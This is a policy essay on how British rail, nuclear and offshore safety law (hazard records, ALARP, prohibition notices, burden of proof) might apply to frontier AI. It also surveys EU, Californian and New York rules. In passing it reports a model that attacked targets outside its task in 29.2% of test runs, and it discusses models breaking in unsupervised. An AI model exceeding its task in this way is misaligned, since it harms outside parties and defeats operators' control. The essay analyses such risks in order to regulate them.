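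The developer has too little data to rule out true values of *N* and *u* that are each ten times higher or lower, so the answer could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1,000. That range could support almost any decision, from release with no further safeguards to no release at all. The calculation is more useful for comparing safeguards, because a filter that halves *f* halves the expected deaths, whatever the other values are.

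Unauthorised break-ins are easier to measure, because the developer can run the model many times and count them. If the developer sees none in 3,000 runs, a rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If customers started a million runs a day, there could still be up to 1,000 break-ins a day. To rule out more than one a day with the same confidence, the developer would need about three million runs without a break-in, and the test runs would have to resemble real use.

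Fraud is much more common, and an explicit estimate would work best there. Victims report some of their losses, so a developer could compare its estimate with those reports.

### Why the railway's numbers do not carry over

The regulation also sets design targets for failures of electrical, electronic and programmable systems. A company that meets a target need not reduce the risk of those failures further.

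| Accident that the failure could directly cause | Design target |
|---|---|
| Affects a large number of people and causes multiple deaths | At most 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour (one in a billion hours) |
| Affects a very small number of people and causes at least one death | At most 10⁻⁷ failures per operating hour (one in 10 million hours) |

"Directly" means that no other failure has to happen first. The company can use a less demanding target if other barriers make the system equally safe. It must also control faults in design and manufacture through suitable quality processes. The targets apply to particular functions, such as automatic braking, and the regulation forbids using them as an overall target for a country's railway.

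The railways' limit of one failure per billion hours would not transfer directly to a frontier model, because many copies can run at once. A million copies running continuously would accumulate 8.76 billion hours a year. At that failure rate, there would be about nine failures a year, each of which could kill many people. A target for AI would have to limit the total risk across all copies.

Showing that a system meets the target is also difficult. By the same rule of thumb, it takes about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 units running continuously. ORR warns that service history alone is unlikely to prove that such a system is safe, and expects evidence about its engineering, such as backup components. A million copies of a model could reach three billion hours in about four months, but only after release. Most of those hours would involve harmless tasks,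 and a trick that defeated one copy's safeguards would probably work on every copy. Developers cannot yet make up for this by analysing a model's design the way engineers analyse a braking system.

### The hazard record and the independent assessor

The proposer enters every hazard in a hazard record, with the safeguards, the assumptions, the test it used and who is responsible for controlling the hazard. The operator keeps the record after the change and updates it when new hazards or accident data appear. A company that cannot control a hazard alone must pass the matter to another. The hazard then counts as controlled only when the other company has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on a solution.

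This rule would be valuable for AI. Model 5's developer could not close the break-in hazard just by telling customers in its terms of use to supervise the model. Customers would have to agree to supervise it and check that they could do so while it worked through the night.

An independent assessment body examines how the proposer applied the method and the results. The body must meet a recognised standard of competence, but can be part of the proposer's company. ORR looks for assessors who have separate line management, had no part in designing the safeguards, and are free from undue commercial influence. The proposer can reject the assessor's conclusions if it records its reasons. It then signs a declaration that all identified hazards are under control. Some changes also need ORR's authorisation, but ORR must accept the declaration unless it can show a substantial safety risk.

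Such an assessor has much less power than ONR. If a government adopted the method for AI without a regulator able to refuse a release, a developer could choose its own test, pay its own assessor and overrule the result.

### What the developer would still owe

Writers on frontier AI seem to have paid almost no attention to the railway method as a whole, although they use parts of it under other names. The method's main advantage is that a developer cannot cover every danger with one general claim, such as "Model 5 is no riskier than Model 4". The table applies the method to the four hazards.

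| Hazard | Most suitable test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Code of practice | Could pass for ordinary criminals, but not for a foreign state without further evidence |
| Fraud through the chat service | Comparison with Model 4, checked against an explicit estimate | Could pass if the developer first showed that Model 4's risk was acceptable |
| Break-ins by the model working alone | Explicit estimate from test runs | Fails until the developer has far more test data or stronger barriers |
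| Help with a biological weapon | Explicit estimate | Fails as a calculation because the range is too wide, so the developer needs a detailed written argument or tighter limits |

The written argument for the biological hazard would amount to a small safety case. The method would therefore still require safety cases, but it could limit them to the dangers that neither a proven code nor an acceptable reference system covers.

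A failed test would not necessarily stop the whole release, because the developer could change the system and repeat the assessment. For example, it could limit Model 5 to one-hour tasks without a web browser and offer the advanced biology functions only to laboratories it had checked. Some hazards would then be smaller, and others would be close enough to Model 4's for a comparison. Once it had the evidence, the developer could add the day-long tasks as a separate significant change.

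## What does "as low as reasonably practicable" require, and could it set the standard for AI?

British safety law usually requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the next safeguard would cost far more than it is worth, and rarely sets a fixed limit on the risk itself. Offshore, nuclear and railway operators all have to meet this test, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), with or without a safety case. An AI law could adopt it, but developers would have to apply it without knowing how likely the worst accidents are.

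### A death in a coal mine

The test comes from the Court of Appeal's 1949 decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A miner had died when an unsupported section of an underground road collapsed. The Coal Board argued that it would cost too much to shore up every road. The miner's side replied that the Board only had to support the roads that needed it, so it should have assessed the danger in each place.

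Lord Justice Asquith held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner could refuse a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two. A company may therefore have to pay for a safeguard that costs more than the harm it prevents.

ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors reissued in October 2025, simplifies the test to two questions: what more could the company do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do it? The company usually answers in words. A calculation of costs and benefits can support the answer but cannot replace it.

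Courts have been inconsistent about whether the disproportion must be "gross". Fingleton notes that in early cases, courts asked only whether the precautions were disproportionate to the risk. In 2011 Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute, but lawyers disagree about whether his remark binds other courts. Fingleton's review proposed dropping the gross disproportion test, which regulators still apply. The law firm Burges Salmon, which made a submission to the review on this issue, describes the proposal as giving effect to Mance's remark.

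### The words of the 1974 Act and the challenge from Brussels

Parliament wrote "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP) into the 1974 Act, and regulators say ALARP because it is more convenient. A 2026 draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* treats the two terms as interchangeable when inspectors assess a safety case, although courts apply the statutory words. In a prosecution, the company must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

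The European Commission thought this duty too weak. It took Britain to the European Court of Justice in case C-127/05, arguing that a 1989 directive made employers responsible for all harm to their workers' safety and health, apart from harm caused by unforeseeable or exceptional events. On that view, employers could not have used the cost of a precaution as a defence. In June 2007 the court dismissed the case, finding that the directive did not impose liability without fault and that the Commission had not shown that the British wording breached it.

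Lawmakers could still adopt the Commission's position for AI and make developers liable for severe harm whatever the precautions would have cost. Courts would then not have to weigh that cost against the risk. But liability would apply only after the harm had happened, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed a million people.

### Good practice comes before arithmetic

Most companies satisfy ALARP by following relevant good practice, the established controls for a familiar danger, without calculating anything. ONR ranks sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Officially approved codes come first, followed by regulators' published guidance, other written standards, and unwritten practices that are well established in an industry.

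Good practice here means practice that is good enough. ONR tells inspectors that they should not normally ask for best practice, which goes beyond what the law requires. ONR also warns that good practice is less helpful for novel or high risks, where it is only a starting point for a fuller argument.

Frontier AI has both problems, since the risks are new and some may be very large. A developer could still follow good practice for ordinary parts of its work, such as controlling which employees can access a model's weights, but there is no established way to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon.

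### Which risks does society tolerate?

ALARP does not set a maximum risk, so HSE added one, using guideline figures for a person's chance of being killed in a year. HSE first set out this approach in 1988 for nuclear power stations and extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

| Band | Worker | Member of the public | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|---|
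| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Expects the company to reduce the risk or stop, except in unusual circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Checks that the company has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Does not usually seek further improvement |

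The upper limit for the public is ten times stricter than the one for workers because workers choose their jobs and are paid for them, while neighbours have the risk imposed on them. The legal duty applies in every band. As ONR explains, a company can therefore meet its ALARP duty and still run an unacceptable risk if nobody knows a practicable way to make the plant safer. ONR would then expect the company to shut the plant unless there was no safer alternative.

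Limits on each person's risk work for a factory with neighbours, but they would miss most of the danger from AI. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people, who could be any of Britain's 69 million. Each person's chance of dying in it would be about 1 in 690 million a year, roughly 700 times below the broadly acceptable line, although the disaster would kill six times as many people as Piper Alpha.

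HSE therefore has a separate guideline for large accidents. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The hypothetical model meets this guideline, but only because the guideline sets the same limit for 1,000 deaths as for 50. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 1,000 deaths would be 1 in 100,000 a year, and the model's risk would be ten times the limit.

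If an AI law combined HSE's limits on individual risk with Fingleton's presumption that very low risks are low enough, it could exempt a developer from reducing the risk of a national disaster. An AI standard would need to start from the number of people one event could kill.

### What is a safeguard worth?

The same invented model illustrates the cost test. Its expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year (1,000 ÷ 10,000). Suppose a safeguard would halve the probability, preventing an average of 0.05 deaths a year. If officials value preventing a death at £2 million (a comparison in Fingleton's review implies that the Treasury's figure is about £1.8 million), the safeguard is worth £100,000 a year.

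Gross disproportion raises the amount the developer must be willing to spend. No court has fixed a multiplier. ONR cites factors that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in the 1980s, which were up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for higher ones. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to pay up to £1 million a year for the safeguard.

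Now suppose that the estimate of the probability is wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

| True yearly chance of the disaster | Value of halving it | Required spending at a factor of 2 | Required spending at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | £1,000 a year | £2,000 a year | £10,000 a year |
| 1 in 10,000 | £100,000 a year | £200,000 a year | £1 million a year |
| 1 in 100 | £10 million a year | £20 million a year | £100 million a year |

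British lawyers have argued for decades over the choice of multiplier, which changes the answer fivefold, but uncertainty about the probability of disaster changes it ten-thousandfold. For a frontier model, then, who has to prove how likely the disaster is matters much more than whether the disproportion must be "gross".

ONR also allows the calculation to include clean-up and wider economic damage when an accident affects people outside the site. If the disaster caused £10 billion of such damage, halving its annual probability from 1 in 10,000 would be worth another £500,000 a year, five times the value of the lives saved.

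### Who has proposed a similar test for AI?

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024 borrowed the idea of an upper limit. They promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments include nothing as demanding as ALARP for risks below the thresholds.

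European and American lawmakers have come closer to ALARP. The EU's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reduce risks as far as technically feasible. Read literally, this does not let providers take cost into account. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) criticised similar wording in an earlier draft as unworkable and preferred a test of reasonableness. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to take "reasonable care" against unreasonable risks of critical harm. American courts often judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent, which amounts to a disproportion factor of 1.

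Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case in which a model is unacceptable if its yearly chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is at least 1 in 10 million. They present this threshold only as an illustration and do not claim that the sketch would be sufficient even for near-future models.

Buhl's single limit is very demanding. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, ONR's assessment principles set a nuclear site an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 a year and an objective of 1 in 10 million. Buhl's limit equals the objective, though for accidents ten times as large. Nuclear engineers support such figures by combining failure rates for thousands of pumps, valves and power supplies, but AI developers have no similar rates to combine.

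A single limit also gives a company no reason to reduce a model's risk further once the model meets it. Two models with risks of 1 in 11 million and 1 in 11 billion would both be acceptable, even if a cheap filter could make the first as safe as the second. ALARP would require the filter. The limit also applies to each model separately, so if 50 models that each just met it were in use, the combined chance of a disaster would be about 1 in 200,000 a year.

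### Working with an unknown probability

A developer that cannot estimate a probability can still ask how high it would have to be for a safeguard to be compulsory. The calculation runs backwards:

break-even probability = *C* ÷ (*s* × *D* × *V* × *F*)

Here *C* is the yearly cost of the safeguard, *s* the share of the risk it removes, *D* the number of deaths, *V* the value of preventing one death and *F* the disproportion factor. With the earlier figures, a safeguard that costs £1 million a year breaks even at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. If the death toll were a million, a safeguard that cost £100 million a year and halved the risk would break even at 1 in 100,000.

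The developer would then have to show that the true probability was below the break-even point, or pay for the safeguard. Comparing the probability with the break-even point is easier than estimating it, because some safeguards are so cheap that almost any plausible figure justifies them. This rule also makes the developer pay when the probability is uncertain, and the developer is in the best position to reduce that uncertainty. A developer that wanted to avoid an expensive safeguard would have a reason to pay for better evidence.

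The method can also lead to too much spending. Somebody could describe a disaster that kills a billion people and give it a probability of one in a billion, and the formula would justify spending £10 million a year to halve that probability. British law partly addresses this, because a company must assess only reasonably foreseeable risks. Experts disagree about which AI disasters qualify, so a regulator would have to publish a list of dangers developers must consider. Developers might also not know *s*, since nobody can be sure how much a new safeguard helps until attackers have tried to get round it.

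For these reasons, the two plain questions in ONR's guide are probably more useful for AI than the formula. A developer could list every safeguard it had considered and explain why it had rejected each one. ONR expects something like this from nuclear companies facing a novel risk, who should start from the safest option, consider partial measures and combinations, and record their reasons. Reviewers could challenge the developer's reasons without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe.

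### Whose losses count?

Under ALARP, a company must consider harm to everyone it puts at risk, including people who have never dealt with it. It must also consider dangers from outside the business that it can reduce. An AI developer therefore could not ignore fraud or sabotage by its customers just because the customers broke the law. If a filter or an identity check could reduce the danger, the developer would have to include it in its assessment.

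Only the company's own sacrifice can be weighed against the reduction in risk. ONR counts lost profit as a cost, for example when a power station has to shut down while engineers fit new equipment. It does not accept inability to pay as a reason to omit a safeguard, and it holds companies of all sizes to the same standard. Applied to AI, this rule would hold a start-up with a dangerous model to the same standard as a large developer.

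Counting lost profit as a cost could badly weaken the duty for AI, because the more profitable a model was, the weaker the duty to delay it would be. Suppose a developer could halve the risk in the earlier example by spending three more months on safeguards, and the new model would be in use for a year and bring in an extra £50 million of profit a month. The delay would cost £150 million, which is more than the developer would have to spend even if the yearly chance of disaster were 1 in 100, so it could release the model at once.

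ONR's rules limit this problem in two ways. A company may count only the additional loss, so an AI developer would have to subtract sales that it postponed and customers who stayed with the old model. And no cost can justify an intolerable risk. A 1 in 100 yearly chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people would be far above any limit that British regulators use, so lost profit should be irrelevant. An AI law that adopted the cost test without an upper limit on risk would lose this protection.

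A company cannot justify leaving out a safeguard by pointing to losses to the public, such as pollution from gas burned while the safeguard keeps a nuclear station closed. Fingleton wanted the law to consider whether a measure "might prevent a desirable activity from taking place". AI developers would often invoke such a clause, since almost any restriction on a general-purpose model prevents some desirable activity. Their claims about future cures or economic growth would also be harder to check than the output of a power station. It would be safer to let a regulator weigh those benefits than to let each developer use them as a defence.

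### Can a rival's conduct excuse a developer?

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a serious argument for such a policy, since a careful company that stops alone may lose its customers to a careless one. Suppose the careful company's model has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the total risk falls by 1 in 10,000. The pause would raise the total risk only if the rival's risk rose by more than a tenth. That could happen if the rival gained many users or lost a source of safety research, but the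 company would have to show that it would.

Under ALARP, the company could not use this argument to excuse itself. Its assessment covers its own risks and sacrifice, and ONR tells neighbouring nuclear sites to keep their justifications separate unless one company owns both. The danger from the rival's model would not count, though the profit lost to the rival would count as a cost, within the limits above.

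The regulator has more freedom. ONR decides whether a company has complied with the law separately from how to respond, and in choosing its response it can consider the effect on risks elsewhere, including at another company's site. An AI regulator with the same discretion could let a careful developer continue if stopping it would make the public less safe. It could also examine the rival developer, which a company deciding alone cannot do.

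This division suits AI well. The developer would still have to admit that its safeguards fell short, and someone with no financial interest would judge whether competition justified an exception. Anthropic's policy leaves both judgements to Anthropic. However, a domestic regulator could do little about a foreign rival, so the competition argument would be hardest to reject in that case.

The duty can become stricter when one developer fits a safeguard at a reasonable cost, because the others will then find it hard to claim that the safeguard is impracticable. A safeguard that no developer has fitted may still be practicable, since a whole industry can neglect a precaution that it could easily afford.

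### A duty that tightens, and its critics

Advocates like ALARP mainly because the standard rises without a new law. ONR expects good practice to change as people learn more about a hazard or invent better controls, and it expects operators to compare old plants with modern standards. Buhl and colleagues argue for safety cases on the grounds that rules are slow to change, and this argument also supports a duty like ALARP. They add that fixed rules give developers no reason to go beyond them.

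For AI, the duty would cover models already in use. If researchers found a better way to detect stolen accounts, a developer would have to consider adding it to last year's model as well as the next one. ONR sometimes accepts that an old plant is not worth upgrading, but typically only when the company has irrevocably fixed a closing date within ten years. It generally does not accept a short period of exposure as enough reason on its own, so a developer could not justify a weakly protected model just by calling it a two-week preview.

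Critics reply, as Fingleton did about nuclear licensing, that companies never know when they have done enough and that the duty can keep making requirements stricter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has gone further than the British review. According to the Los Angeles Times' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a landmark radiation* (2026), it proposes to abandon the related requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". It would keep the existing dose limits and require stricter protection as doses approached them.

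In an interview published in Federal News Network's *NRC seeks ‘clarity’ in revisiting decades-old radiation policies* (2026), the commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared the principle to a rule that drivers on a road with a 55 mph limit must also go as slowly as reasonably achievable. He argued that drivers, police officers and courts would interpret that rule differently, and the road would be no safer. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, warned that parts of the proposal could raise permitted doses in some cases while keeping them below the cap.

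Nieh's argument is reasonable where a good limit exists. Radiation has a unit, instruments can measure it, and scientists have studied its effects for decades. Even so, drivers who slow to below the speed limit near a school still benefit the people there. AI has no unit of danger comparable to the sievert and no instrument to measure it. If a government removed the open-ended duty from an AI law, the law would be left with limits that nobody could measure.

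The complaint about the ratchet also concerns an industry that has already reduced its risks to a very low level. AI developers are at a much earlier stage, and many improvements are probably still cheap. But an AI regulator should plan for the same problem by reviewing its guidance at fixed intervals and removing safeguards that have proved useless.

### What the 2025 guidance corrects

Britain has tried to make ALARP more predictable without abandoning it. On 26 November 2025, ministers published *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles that officials wrote with regulators and the nuclear industry. It covers both ALARP and "best available techniques", the equivalent test for environmental protection. Under the overarching principle, companies and regulators should consider all of a site's risks together. There are also three supporting principles each for behaviour, communication and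 process.

The guidance mainly addresses the difficulty of deciding when "enough evidence is enough". Companies had told officials that this uncertainty led to overcautious decisions, demands for further proof and searches for a single perfect solution. Some precautions had increased another risk. The guidance reminds companies and officials that the law does not require the lowest possible risk at any cost. They may rely on judgement and rough estimates where a detailed study would add little, and should keep to earlier decisions unless circumstances change.

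The guidance also warns about safety margins that compound. If an engineer doubles each of five estimates for safety and multiplies them together, the result is 32 times too high. The company may then spend money on a danger that is much smaller than calculated. Under the guidance, both sides should understand how far such an assessment differs from the real risk.

Under other principles, a regulator should explain what further work is needed, a company should seek clarification when it is unsure, and either should be able to get an independent second opinion. Organisations should also watch for one strong voice dominating a decision. In a letter the same day, the UK prime minister told the sector to treat time as a risk factor and move on once further safeguards offered only marginal benefit.

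The guidance creates no new duties, and companies and regulators can ignore it without penalty. Changes to the law may matter more. Fingleton wanted to replace gross disproportion with a list of factors, but in March 2026 the UK government chose instead to define that term in legislation for the nuclear industry. It promised to consult by the summer and finish by the end of the year. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) announced a separate consultation in July on its assessment principles.

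An AI regulator could borrow much of the guidance, especially the second opinions and the acceptance of rough estimates. But it would be dangerous to copy the passage suggesting that companies need less evidence when a risk of harm would be difficult to measure or to distinguish from everyday risks. In the nuclear industry, a risk that is difficult to measure is usually very small, because scientists know roughly what radiation does. With a frontier model, the risk may be difficult to measure because nobody has found a way to test for it. A developer in that position would need to provide more evidence or accept tighter limits on what the model could do.

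## What legal powers stand behind these regimes, and which exist for frontier AI?

British operators can go to prison for breaking safety law, and an inspector can stop their work without going to court. Regulators of frontier AI have weaker powers. The European Commission can fine a developer and restrict its model, and California can fine developers that break its reporting rules. Britain's AI Security Institute cannot compel a developer to do anything.

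### Offences that need no accident

The UK's *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, as amended, makes it an offence to install or operate a reactor on an unlicensed site, even if the reactor harms nobody. In England, Wales and Scotland the penalty is up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both. Breaking a licence condition carries the same penalty. The licensee is guilty of the breach, and so is anyone with duties on the site who committed it.

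ONR can also revoke a licence at any time. ONR says the licensee usually starts the process, typically when it has finished with a site. Revocation would be a poor response to a careless operator because the radioactive material would still be there. The Act therefore lets ONR keep giving directions to a former licensee until the danger has gone, and disobeying them is an offence. An AI regulator that revoked a developer's licence would need a similar power, since the model's weights would still exist.

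Nuclear operators must also compensate people for harm from a nuclear accident, even if the operator was not careless. Victims can claim for up to 30 years, and the operator needs insurance or other funds that ministers have approved.

Offshore, the operator of a production platform must submit its safety case at least six months before it starts work and may not start until the regulator has accepted it. The owner of a drilling rig must allow three months. Operating without acceptance is an offence under the 1974 Act. For some lesser duties, such as arranging independent checks of safety equipment, a company can defend itself by proving that an outsider was at fault and that it took all reasonable precautions, but the offshore regulations offer no such defence for operating without acceptance.

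Elliott and Appleby stress in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* that the general duties in the 1974 Act carry criminal sanctions, not civil ones. The maximum was originally an unlimited fine, and a 2008 law added prison for most offences. Directors and managers can also be guilty if the company's offence happened with their consent or through their neglect.

### What an inspector can do without a court

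Section 20 of the 1974 Act lets inspectors enter a workplace at any reasonable time, or at any time if they think the situation is dangerous. They can take samples and photographs, copy documents, have equipment tested, and require people to answer questions. Inspectors from HSE and ORR use these powers, and the Energy Act 2013 gives ONR's inspectors similar ones.

An inspector who finds a breach can serve an improvement notice, which sets a deadline of at least 21 days for putting it right. An inspector who believes there is a risk of serious injury can serve a prohibition notice, which can stop the activity at once. The company can appeal either notice to an employment tribunal. An appeal suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal decides otherwise.

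Recent notices at nuclear sites mostly concern familiar dangers. ONR served improvement notices on EDF and Trillium Flow Services over asbestos at the Torness power station, and later gave both companies more time to comply. Five contractors at Hinkley Point C received enforcement notices after inspectors found too few emergency exits, no adequate fire risk assessment and combustible material on an escape staircase, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Hinkley faces fire safety action*. ONR's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* reports that EDF complied with another notice after an incident at Hartlepool power station in November 2025. These cases are too few to show how often ONR uses notices, but they suggest that inspectors use them for asbestos and fire risks as well as for reactors.

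ONR also assigns each site one of three levels of attention (routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced), which have no legal force of their own. ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) reports that Devonport Royal Dockyard returned to the routine level after sustained improvements in safety, while ONR moved Hartlepool from enhanced to significantly enhanced during the year. Hartlepool had agreed an improvement plan, but a long shutdown of both reactors slowed the work, and reportable events increased.

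In the same year, ONR accepted Hartlepool's updated safety case for its ageing graphite core and lifted a hold point, which allowed the reactors to run for longer. ONR can assess the core separately from the station's management because graphite loses weight however well managers run the station. But the argument for running longer still relies on staff following its limits, so a decline in management should make ONR more cautious about accepting that argument.

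### The accused must prove that nothing more was practicable

In most criminal trials the prosecution has to prove every part of the offence. Under *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974), a company accused of failing to do what was reasonably practicable must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it could not reasonably have done more. The prosecution must first prove, to a higher standard, that the company exposed people to a real risk.

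Section 40 shapes decisions long before any trial. The legal column in SHP (2023), a trade magazine for safety managers, points clients to it when they ask whether they have done enough. A company that expects to bear the burden of proof has a reason to record which safeguards it rejected and why, and much of a safety case consists of that record.

According to Hansard (1975), an MP asked the government in February 1975 to move the burden of proof to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused because defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty. In 2002, the Court of Appeal held in *Davies* that section 40 was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because the defendant knows best what it did and why, and partly because the offence did not then carry a prison sentence. The second reason has been weaker since the 2008 law, but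 courts still apply section 40.

For AI, the burden of proof could decide most cases. Suppose a model helps someone attack a water company, and nobody is certain whether a better filter would have stopped the attack. A prosecutor who had to prove that a better filter was practicable would probably lose. Under a rule like section 40, the developer would lose unless it could show that it had tried the alternatives or had good reason not to.

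But a court would have to acquit a developer that proved nobody knew how to make its model safer, even if many people had died. A regulator needs the power to refuse permission so that it can stop activities that remain too dangerous even with every known precaution.

### One prosecution from each industry

| Industry | What happened | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Sellafield Ltd failed to carry out annual security checks on its computer systems that it had promised in a plan ONR had approved | £332,500 in October 2024 |
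| Offshore | A well on Total's Elgin platform leaked more than 6,000 tonnes of gas and condensate from March 2012, and the company evacuated 238 people | £1.125 million in December 2015 |
| Rail | A passenger train hit debris from a faulty drain near Stonehaven in August 2020, killing three people | £6.7 million for Network Rail in September 2023 |

The Sellafield case is the closest parallel to AI, because the company broke its own approved plan and ONR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. A similar power in an AI law could let a regulator prosecute a developer for neglecting the security of its weights before anyone stole them. The prosecution seems to have played a part in improving Sellafield's cyber security. In November 2025 ONR reduced its attention to the company's cyber security by one level and agreed five further outcomes for the next two years. But ONR had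 been pressing the company in other ways too, so the fine may have contributed little.

These fines have weaknesses as punishments. Sellafield Ltd and Network Rail belong to the state, so their fines moved public money from one part of government to another. The courts fined Total and Network Rail more than three years after the accidents, by which time a frontier developer would have replaced its model several times. A prohibition notice would suit AI better than a prosecution because an inspector can serve it the same day.

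### Britain: an institute without powers

AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no statutory powers and tests models with companies' consent. It can publish what it finds, but it cannot demand a model, enter an office or delay a release. The Next Web reported on 28 September 2026 that AISI had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's protections against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out an attack on targets outside its task. OpenAI had begun to roll out the model on 3 September with the protections on. It may have seen the results before then, but it alone decided whether to release the model.

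UK ministers promised in July 2024 to introduce legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

Existing law may already apply to some frontier AI developers. Section 3 of the 1974 Act, which sets out an employer's duty to people outside the firm, has no exception for software, and some frontier research takes place in London. If a model developed there exposed people to physical danger, HSE could argue that section 3 applied and that section 40 required the developer to prove it had done all that was reasonably practicable. Nobody is known to have tried this. It could be hard to show that a model in London caused an injury elsewhere, and HSE has few people who could assess a frontier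 model. A short amendment naming AI developers as duty holders would be clearer than waiting for a test case.

The government would also have to decide where to place an AI regulator, since AISI's parent department promotes the AI industry. ONR faces a similar problem. It notes that its administrative sponsorship was due to move on 1 August 2026 from the Department for Work and Pensions to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which is responsible for getting new nuclear stations built. ONR keeps its own legal powers, but after Piper Alpha ministers thought it wise to separate safety from energy policy.

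### The European Union: strong powers, used after release

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one. These developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, test the model, reduce severe risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

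The Commission can use its powers in stages:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. If those are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access, including to source code.
3. It can ask the developer to comply with the Act or, where an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, to reduce that risk.
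4. It can ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

A developer that refuses access, gives misleading information or ignores a requested measure faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, more than 70 times what Network Rail paid after Stonehaven.

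The Commission is not known to have imposed any fine or market restriction in its first two months with these powers. This is unsurprising, because it must give a developer its preliminary findings and a chance to reply before fining it.

In other respects the Commission is weaker than a British inspector. The rules on general-purpose models give it no right to enter a developer's premises and no power that works as fast as a prohibition notice. It has to establish a breach, or a serious concern, and the developer holds most of the evidence. The Act shifts the burden to a developer that wants to escape the systemic-risk rules, which must argue that its model is an exception, and to one that does not follow the voluntary code of practice, which must show that its own methods are adequate. Even if a model were withdrawn from the European market, the company could still use it in its own laboratory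 in California.

### American states and the White House accord

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. It requires developers that have annual revenues above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which European market powers barely cover. The law protects employees who report dangers.

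California's requirement that a company follow its own framework resembles a nuclear licence condition, but no Californian official judges whether the framework is adequate, as ONR does for a licensee's arrangements. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the change with its reasons. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than half an hour.

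New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, WXXI News reported in October. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That was the closest an American state had come to a British-style general safety duty. The amended act follows California in requiring published frameworks and incident reports. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois legislators have also taken up a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

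The 2025 version of another Californian bill, SB 813, proposed that private bodies approved by the state certify models. Certification would be voluntary and would help protect developers against lawsuits over injuries. This reverses the nuclear arrangement, in which a licence comes with stricter liability and compulsory insurance. The scheme could draw companies into outside scrutiny without coercion, but the certifiers would compete for customers who wanted legal protection at the lowest cost.

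On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary federal agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Days later he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Clayton cannot fine a developer or stop a release under the accord, because only legislation could create such powers.

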